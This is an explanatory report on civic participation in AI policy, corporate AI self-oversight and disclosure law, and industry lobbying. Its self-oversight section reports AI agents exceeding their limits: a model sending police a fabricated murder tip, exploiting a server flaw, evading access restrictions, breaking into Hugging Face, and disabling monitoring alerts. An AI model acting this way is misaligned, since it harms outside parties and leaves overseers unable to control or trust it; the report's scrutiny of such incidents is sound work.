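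Their answer was D, which, according to adambrown.info's reading notes *Riker and Ordeshook a theory of the calculus of voting*, includes a sense of civic duty, satisfaction from voting, and the wish to affirm one's party or one's own influence. Some of these motives are about duty and others about expression. Football supporters cheer without expecting to change the score, and people may vote or march for similar reasons.

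The problem with D is that it can explain any choice, because we can always say that it was large for people who acted and small for people who didn't. Ordeshook acknowledged this in *William H. Riker and Peter C. Ordeshook. 1968* (2006), a look back at the article, where he wrote that adding D raised the question of whether he and Riker had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. He also recalled that they had originally wanted to show that people respond to how close an election is, not to explain why people vote at all, and he admitted that their data on the effect of closeness were weak.

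That original aim suggests using the formula to predict what will change the number of people who act. For example, it predicts that more people will vote when a race is close, and that more will comment when commenting takes less time. It is poor at predicting the number itself, because nobody can observe D directly. D also varies with the kind of act. Many people learn as children that voting is a duty, but few can have learned this about answering a consultation on AI safety standards. People presumably also get more satisfaction from expressing a view on issues with familiar sides. So the fact that millions vote is weak evidence that many would take part in AI oversight.

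Another reply is that people care about others. If the citizen in the example counted everyone's gain as fully as her own, her comment would be worth the whole $200 to her and she would write it. Since the comment costs $60, she would still write it if she valued a dollar for a stranger at more than 30 cents. This makes acting on large public risks look quite reasonable, unless p is effectively zero, as when the official never reads the comment and it is worthless even to an altruist.

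Organisers can also lower C. If a campaign group explains the rule and supplies a draft, so that commenting takes three minutes instead of three hours, the cost falls from $60 to $1. A very mild sense of duty is then enough to make someone comment. Protest seems to depend heavily on such help. *The Political Consequences of Work* (Selenko, Schilbach and colleagues, 2025) reviews 87 studies of how work affects politics. It reports that people who thought their jobs were getting worse were more supportive of protests against austerity, but that actual protest depended on having structures and support groups to organise it.

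Organisers do not fully solve Olson's problem, because somebody has to pay for the organising. The money may come from a foundation, a rich donor or a body that already exists for another purpose, such as a union. Whether such a funder is available depends partly on the issue.

### Who pays and who gains

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread thinly over many. He set out this scheme in full in the last chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which grew out of sending students to study government agencies. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he thought economic theories of regulation were misguided and wanted to test them, above all the theory of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

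His scheme has four cases. The examples in brackets come from a Stanford teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

- Interest group politics: a few gain and a few pay, so organised groups fight each other (telecommunications).
- Client politics: a few gain and many pay a little, so the winners lobby and hardly anyone resists (rivers and harbours projects).
- Entrepreneurial politics: many gain a little and a few pay, so the losers resist and the policy needs a skilled advocate to stir up everyone else (closing tax loopholes).
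- Majoritarian politics: many gain and many pay, so neither side has much reason to organise, and the outcome depends on general opinion (welfare increases).

Capture is most likely in client politics, because the regulator hears from only one side. AI rules fall into all four cases, depending on their details.

| Possible rule | Who would pay | Who would gain | Wilson's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before a model's release | A few AI developers | Everyone, through a lower risk | Entrepreneurial |
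| Limits on a data centre in one town | The developer and the landowner | People living nearby | Interest group |
| Payment for copyrighted training material | AI developers | Publishers, record labels, authors | Interest group |
| Public money to protect one occupation from AI | Taxpayers | Workers in that occupation | Client |
| Tax-funded retraining for anyone who loses a job | Taxpayers | Workers in many occupations | Majoritarian |

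Safety testing is the hardest of these to build public support for. The companies that would pay for the tests know who they are and what the tests would cost, but the people who would benefit can't tell which of them would otherwise have been harmed, even if the rule works. Such rules do sometimes pass, but they depend on an advocate who can turn a risk everybody shares into a scandal about particular companies, and often on an accident. The usual example is Ralph Nader, whose campaign for car safety did this to American manufacturers in the 1960s.

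A data centre has identifiable neighbours. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proposed centre would cost each nearby household $3,000, and that one more resident speaking at a council hearing raises the chance of refusal by one percentage point. Her expected gain from speaking is $30. If taking part requires three hours of her time, worth $60, she still needs some anger or sense of duty to go. But if a neighbour has already read the plans and cuts the work to one hour, the cost falls to $20, and self-interest alone is enough. Both G and p are much larger for her than for the citizen commenting on a national rule. She also sees the other affected residents in the street, so they may notice if she stays at home.

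For copyright, organisation is the main advantage. A single novelist may lose little from one AI model, but publishers and record labels have more at stake because their catalogues are large, and authors have societies that long predate language models. These groups have already solved Olson's problem for other reasons, so they can turn to AI with little extra effort.

Losing a job is a concentrated harm, and unions can organise around it, but people have a strong reason to act only when they expect to lose their own jobs. A worker who would lose $50,000 and puts the risk at 2 percent has an expected loss of $1,000. If her employer announces a system that could replace her and she raises her estimate to 50 percent, her expected loss is $25,000. Before such an announcement, the threat may worry nearly everyone without moving many of them to act.

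### Time, money and skills

So far the citizens in the example have differed only in what they stand to gain. In reality, some people also find it much harder than others to make the same comment. Brady, Verba and Schlozman, in *Beyond SES* (1995), proposed that political participation depends on three resources: time, money and civic skills. They define civic skills as the ability to communicate and organise. People acquire these skills early in life and go on developing them as adults, in workplaces and other non-political settings.

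Skills affect both sides of the formula. Someone who writes reports for a living might finish a comment in one hour instead of three, which lowers C, and the comment may also be more persuasive, which raises p. This advantage is probably greater on AI policy than on most subjects, because a useful comment may have to deal with test methods and legal definitions.

The evidence is stronger for money and skills than for free time. Selenko and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were more likely to take part, a robust link, and that using more skills at work was generally linked to taking part too. They found no link with working hours. Hours at work are an imperfect measure of free time, since someone with a short working week may be looking after children. Still, long working hours don't seem to keep people out of politics. The income result also doesn't fit the simplest version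 of the formula, in which high earners should take part less because each hour costs them more in lost wages.

Selenko and colleagues reviewed 87 studies and concluded that people need both the means to act and a grievance or other motive. In most of the studies, workers who feared losing their jobs took part more, although they trusted politicians less. But in some, very low pay and unwanted flexible contracts did not lead to more participation. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and 21 percent followed them over time, so it is often unclear what caused what.

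### Whether a say at work leads to political activity

In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), the political theorist Carole Pateman argued that people who help make decisions at work come to feel capable of influencing decisions elsewhere, and therefore become more active in politics. Researchers call this spillover. If it is real, giving ordinary employees more say at work would make more people willing to take part in public decisions.

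Many surveys have found the association she predicted. Budd, Lamare and Timming (2018), in *Learning about Democracy at Work*, found that among over 14,000 workers in 27 countries, those with more autonomy and more say in decisions were more politically active. Jirjahn (2025), in *Political Spillovers of Worker Representation*, describes many studies in which union members vote more than other workers, including one of 32 countries. But confident people may both speak up at work and go to political meetings, without either habit causing the other. Unions also mobilise their members directly, which is closer to lowering C than to teaching democracy. Jirjahn thinks workplace democracy is part of the explanation, but notes that researchers have often assumed how it might work without testing it.

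Studies that follow the same people over time have produced conflicting results. Karasek (2004), in *Job Socialization*, compared 1,508 Swedish men in 1968 and 1974. Those whose jobs combined high demands with a lot of freedom to make decisions became more active in politics and in their leisure. Adman (2008), in *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, used a panel survey representative of the Swedish population and found no effect on political participation from practising civic skills or democratic decision-making at work. He argues that earlier research may have overestimated the effect because it relied on surveys taken at a single time. A demanding job with freedom to make decisions is not quite the same as a democratic one, so both results could be right, but Adman's test is closer to Pateman's claim.

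More recent panel studies are more favourable to her. Jirjahn and Le (2022), in *Political Spillovers of Workplace Democracy in Germany*, found that workers were more interested in politics if their workplace had a works council, an elected body that represents staff to management. This held after they allowed for fixed differences between individuals, but only for men. *Empowered for democracy* (2026), which draws partly on long-running British data, finds that supervisors feel more empowered and are more politically involved than other employees, which supports the idea that confidence gained at work carries over into politics. But supervising people is different from sharing decisions with them, and if supervisors gain the most confidence, ordinary workplaces may be widening political inequality.

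The best evidence on cause and effect comes from two experiments in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* (Wu and Paluck, 2020). The larger one took place in a Chinese textile factory, with 65 work groups and 1,752 workers, nearly all of them women. The groups normally began the day with a 20-minute talk from their supervisor. Once a week for six weeks, randomly chosen groups instead held a discussion in which a research assistant encouraged the workers to talk about problems and set their own production goals, while the supervisor kept quiet. In the other groups, an assistant silently watched the usual talk.

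Four weeks after the meetings ended, workers from the discussion groups were less deferential to authority than the others. They also scored higher on interest and participation in politics, at 4.06 against 3.80 on a six-point scale. They had spent only two hours in discussion in total. But the answers were self-reported, and the political questions covered things like how often a worker followed political news. The team that ran the meetings also collected the surveys, so some workers may have felt freer to give these visitors bold answers, although the assistants did not know the hypotheses. The smaller experiment, with 172 administrative staff at an American university, also reduced deference to authority but did not measure participation.

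People's political activity may depend less on whether they have spoken up at work than on how others responded. Geurkink, Akkerman and Sluiter (2025), in *Reinforcing the educational divide at work*, asked 3,037 Dutch workers about their jobs in 2017 and about their political activity a year later. They counted 13 kinds of activity, including voting, and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100, on which the average was 13. Members of works councils scored 2.2 points higher than comparable workers, and union members 1.7 points higher. Having raised a problem at work made no detectable difference, but workers whose colleagues had supported them in doing so scored about one point higher. Because 88 percent of the sample had raised a problem, the study had few workers who had stayed silent for comparison.

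These differences are small. Each extra kind of activity adds 7.7 points to the scale score, so works council membership is associated with about a quarter of an extra activity. Workers with higher education scored 6 points above those with the least education, and workplace experiences explained only 6.7 percent of that total gap. Better-educated workers were more likely to sit on works councils and to have colleagues they could discuss politics with, so work slightly increases the advantage they already have.

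Part of the disagreement comes from how studies define and measure workplace democracy, which *Democratic Spillover from Workplace into Politics* (2021), a review of the research, found to vary widely. Most studies leave out participation in higher-level decisions and the sense of political capability that is supposed to connect work with politics. Pateman's theory is plausible and has some experimental support, but nobody has yet shown convincingly that giving workers more say causes them to do more in politics.

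### Believing that one's act counts

People act on what they believe p to be, which may be far from its true value. That belief depends on whether a person thinks she is capable of taking part and whether she thinks anyone will respond. Pateman's theory is mainly about the first, which political scientists call internal efficacy. In a regional telephone survey, Jian and Jeffres, in *Spanning the Boundaries of Work*, found that internal efficacy helped explain the link between autonomy at work and political involvement. A single survey cannot rule out that the political activity came first and gave people their confidence.

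The response people get when they speak up can encourage or discourage them from taking part. The Loop's *How suppression in the workplace can affect political participation* describes an analysis of 3,129 Dutch workers, in which support from supervisors increased political participation, while suppression reduced some forms of it and stimulated others. An employer who punishes complaints may convince staff that speaking up is useless, which lowers their estimate of p in the formula, and also make them angry enough to want to protest, which raises D. A government that asks for comments on AI and then ignores them may lower people's estimate of p without raising D, because most people who never hear back have suffered no particular harm to be angry about.

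## How AI companies oversee themselves and what they disclose

An AI company tests its own models, keeps the logs and chooses the release date, so it does most of the oversight before outsiders know a model exists. The law now requires some of this work, and the rest depends on promises the companies wrote themselves.

### From safety framework to incident report

A company first writes a safety framework, in which it names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping to build a chemical weapon, and says what it will do when a model has them. The level of ability at which extra precautions begin is called a risk threshold. The company then tests each new model, writes up the risks, decides whether to release it, monitors its use and reports incidents.

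California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, regulates parts of how AI companies oversee themselves and what they disclose through a law called SB 53. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Step | Who decides | Who outside sees the result | Law or promise |
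|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company | Everyone | Law, but the company picks the thresholds |
| Tests before release | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | Everyone, in summary | Law requires a report, but no particular test |
| Risk report | The company | State officials see a summary on internal use; the public sees what the company publishes | Law for the summary, promise for the rest |
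| Release | The company's leaders | Everyone, afterwards | No official has to approve it |
| Monitoring | The company | Hardly anyone | Mostly promise |
| Incident report | The company judges whether an event qualifies | State officials; the public if the company chooses | Law for the gravest incidents, promise for the rest |

A company can release a model that has crossed one of its own risk thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity but would soon be released broadly, with its most powerful cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had set the threshold, measured the model against it and decided how to respond. Companies can also use this freedom to be more careful than their rules require. In May 2025 Anthropic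 put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

Risk reports are arguments for a conclusion. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions they take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In a February 2026 report, it judged the risk to be low but not negligible, even though tests had caught two newer models knowingly giving small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, as Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) recounts. Anthropic now publishes such reports every three to six months. An argument like this is most useful when somebody with no stake in it tries to refute it, as the evaluation group METR did in an October 2026 review.

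### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Under SB 53, developers must publish a framework, review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and, every three months, send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The law also forbids them to lie about these risks or about whether they are following their framework, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

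New York's RAISE Act sets similar requirements but only takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice or in another way.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
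|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

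For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be about $1 million in California, or 26 minutes of sales, and $600 million in Europe.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which are broadly deaths or injuries that follow from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company has no duty to report a failure that falls short of this. As Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, explains, the 15 days run from discovery, so a company that monitors badly has more time to report.

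The law, whose text Sidley reproduces, requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for reports from members of the public as well as developers. But a report has to explain why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and few outsiders would know. Outsiders also won't learn much from what companies file, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

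No comprehensive federal law governs AI. A June 2026 executive order instead directed the administration to draw up a voluntary framework with AI developers, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

### How companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) scored in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems. The graders rely on published documents and on what companies tell them, so a careful company that disclosed little about its work would get a lower grade.

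Five of the eight companies had published a safety framework by then; the three Chinese companies had not. The three companies with the highest grades had all let outside evaluators test models before release. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had also tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 to find problems their own tests may have missed.

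Incident reports are harder to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI each published several in 2026, but readers can't tell from the number of reports whether the two companies' models misbehave more, or whether the companies look harder for misbehavior or admit more of it.

Even leading AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises. Google published the safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and published one in August. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Counting kept promises is a weak measure unless somebody also tracks changes to them, because a company can technically keep a promise by rewriting it before breaking it.

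Legal requirements explain little of the difference between American companies, because SB 53 applies to all the large ones. They may explain more of the gap between them and the Chinese companies, whose government does not require them to publish this kind of framework. Competition clearly matters too. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

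Investors could push either way. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Axios described them as having to convince Wall Street that their business is growing fast while convincing governments that their models are safe. Business customers who trust a model with their data presumably ask more questions about security than people who use a free app. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, but the company also sells mainly to businesses, so either its leadership or its customers could explain its behaviour. Eight companies are too few to separate at least five explanations, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

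### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On one page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

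The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model sends the tip, and the police website flags it as spam | Nobody |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it and shuts down the process | Anthropic |
| 7 October | Anthropic alerts the police | The police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report and the police issue a statement | The public |

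The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. They heard after 81 days, and Anthropic had noticed nothing for the first 72. Most of the delay was therefore a failure of monitoring, which a stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened. SB 53 would almost certainly not have applied, since nobody was hurt, and the nine days between Anthropic noticing and the police hearing would have been within its limit anyway.

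Police found a false tip from Anthropic's Claude in their own records only after the company told them where to look, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That disclosure is the best argument in Anthropic's favour, because the company could have said nothing and probably nobody would have known.

The public still depends on the company for a full account of these incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told each agency and briefed the White House,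 but it named none of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows about the Philadelphia case because the police there disclosed it. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal, but readers have no list of affected sites to check that against.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

The second disclosure had much higher stakes. It came two months later, on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates of discovery.

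Officials spoke first. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but in its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The labs and the government then coordinated their message. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the preceding week as one of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

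Withholding the method is easy to defend because attackers could use it at once, while banks and governments may need years to replace their encryption. Anthropic had disclosed more when the danger was smaller. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) explained in detail how the company's model had found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

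However, withholding the names of the algorithms leaves outsiders unsure which systems are affected. Bitcoin relies on a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the statement does not say whether that mathematics is affected. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and fell back by mid-afternoon. The two companies know what is affected and have brought forward their own switch to newer encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Everyone else can also switch, and the newer standards are public, but a hospital, for example, has to guess which of its systems to replace first.

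Without a date of discovery, outsiders also cannot check whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", though the government presumably can. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). Officials outside the companies did assess the discovery, then, but in private. SB 53's reporting rules probably did not require the companies to tell anyone, because a flaw in old mathematics is not an AI incident.

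### The case for and against self-oversight

Companies can search more records than any outsider could. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and had Claude review them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found no other incidents as severe.

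AI companies can also act at once, faster than any regulator could. After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations without needing a hearing or a court order. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a human.

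The same episodes show why self-oversight is not enough. Anthropic's own search overlooked the missing set of transcripts, which the company found seven months after the incident while assembling records that METR, an outside organisation, had requested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found and published that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), appeared eleven weeks later, alongside an independent report. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that its systems had been broken into, without naming a culprit, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer,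 2026).

A company that designs tests for its own models can also choose scenarios that make them look either safe or impressively principled. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a simulated version of the chief executive had told it to stop. The Bureau points out that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about company incentives and what the results can prove. The lead researcher replied that the scenarios still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. A staged test can reveal a real fault, but it can't show how often the fault occurs outside the test.

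Self-oversight is strong mostly in finding and stopping faults, and weak in judging how serious they are and telling others about them. This suggests leaving the search for faults to companies while letting outsiders check that search and see the incidents that companies chose not to publish.

### When governments compel answers

In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, as CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission has no special authority over AI, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any business, so it can use a company's public statements about safety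 as evidence against that company.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. His office said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint relies on law that was not written for AI, namely the state's Unfair Competition Law and the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

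The complaint illustrates how compelling companies to provide information can reveal more than they disclose voluntarily. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This is one side's account, and the numbers depend heavily on what counts as losing control.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $5 billion if each of a million misled users did.

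OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also cited OpenAI's publications, including its report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

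A company that had published neither would have given him less to quote, and lawyers for the company he quoted may well advise it to write less next time. SB 53's ban on false statements does not prevent this, because silence is not a false statement. Requiring every large developer to report the same kinds of incident, including those in which nobody was hurt, would at least keep the most open company from looking like the worst.

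## Which companies try to shape the rules and which stay out

Some AI companies also try to influence the rules they will have to follow. They join trade associations, fund election campaigns, pay lobbyists to meet lawmakers and officials, and send staff to the groups that draft codes and technical standards. Most companies that build or use AI do none of this.

### How many organisations lobby on AI

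American law requires lobbyists to report every quarter whom they work for and what they lobby on, so outsiders can count them. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Over the same period, the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

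These figures include any lobbyist whose reports mention AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres, even as one item on a long list. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists grew by 2,238, but the total number of federal lobbyists grew by only 1,036. Much of the growth in AI lobbyists therefore probably comes from existing lobbyists adding AI to their work. The count misses some lobbying too, for example when a company writes "energy infrastructure" but means data centres.

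Tanglis and O'Grady compare industry with civil society by counting each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Companies and their trade groups had 5,016 pairings in 2025, or 82 percent of the total. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients had 1,094. The 30 organisations with the most AI lobbyists were all companies or corporate trade groups.

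Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports over $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, 36 percent more than a year earlier. Both sources show rapid growth, but they probably count different things, so their figures can't be combined into one series. A 36 percent rise implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government calls a record for the end of that year.

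Individual companies also report what they spend on federal lobbying. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* article. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Average per quarter |
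|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million | $3.3 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | $1.8 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | $1.1 million |

The totals cover lobbying on every subject, which for Meta and Google includes a lot besides AI. The specialised AI companies spend less but are catching up. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled in a year and OpenAI's almost doubled. In the third quarter, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

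Lobbying budgets pay for meetings with policymakers. In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers from both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Lobbying reports list the subjects and the institutions, but not what anyone asked for.

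The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimate that the whole tech industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023.

### Trade associations and standards groups

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a trade association, had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. An association spreads the cost of lobbying over its members and lets a company support an unpopular position without being named. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) therefore counts companies and associations together, and finds that 11 tech, social media and AI companies and their associations spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026.

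Associations also do work that lobbying registers do not cover. A former chairman of the federal energy regulator represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in talks at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in parts of 13 states. The talks help decide how data centres get power, but Tanglis and O'Grady point out that these talks do not appear in lobbying data.

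Work on technical standards is even less visible. A law may require companies to manage risk properly but leave engineers to define what that involves. For the EU's AI Act, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC does much of this work. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. The work takes years of meetings, which large companies can pay engineers to attend, so this imbalance could arise without anyone being excluded.

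### How the EU code of practice took shape

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a good case for studying influence because its drafts are public. The European Commission opened the process in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each.

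Companies that make general-purpose models could comment on the code like everyone else, but they also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave the companies privileged access. The Commission had a practical reason for the workshops, because the code was voluntary and would achieve little if these companies refused to sign it.

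The most controversial change was to the list of risks that companies must assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to an optional list, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 after missing a deadline in May, names four risks that every developer of the most powerful models must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the critics regained part of what they had lost. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10, partly because the chairs merged some of them.

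By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, along with many small firms. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

Companies had wanted some of the changes, but this does not prove that the workshops caused them. The US government was also pressing the Commission, and the chairs had their own reasons to shorten a long text. The workshop minutes would be better evidence than the drafts, because they could show who asked for which change and what reason they gave.

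### The 2026 elections

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

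Both networks raise money from people in the industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections, though such a gift may free other donors' money for campaigning. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the election. That is more than all organisations together spent on AI lobbying in 2025.

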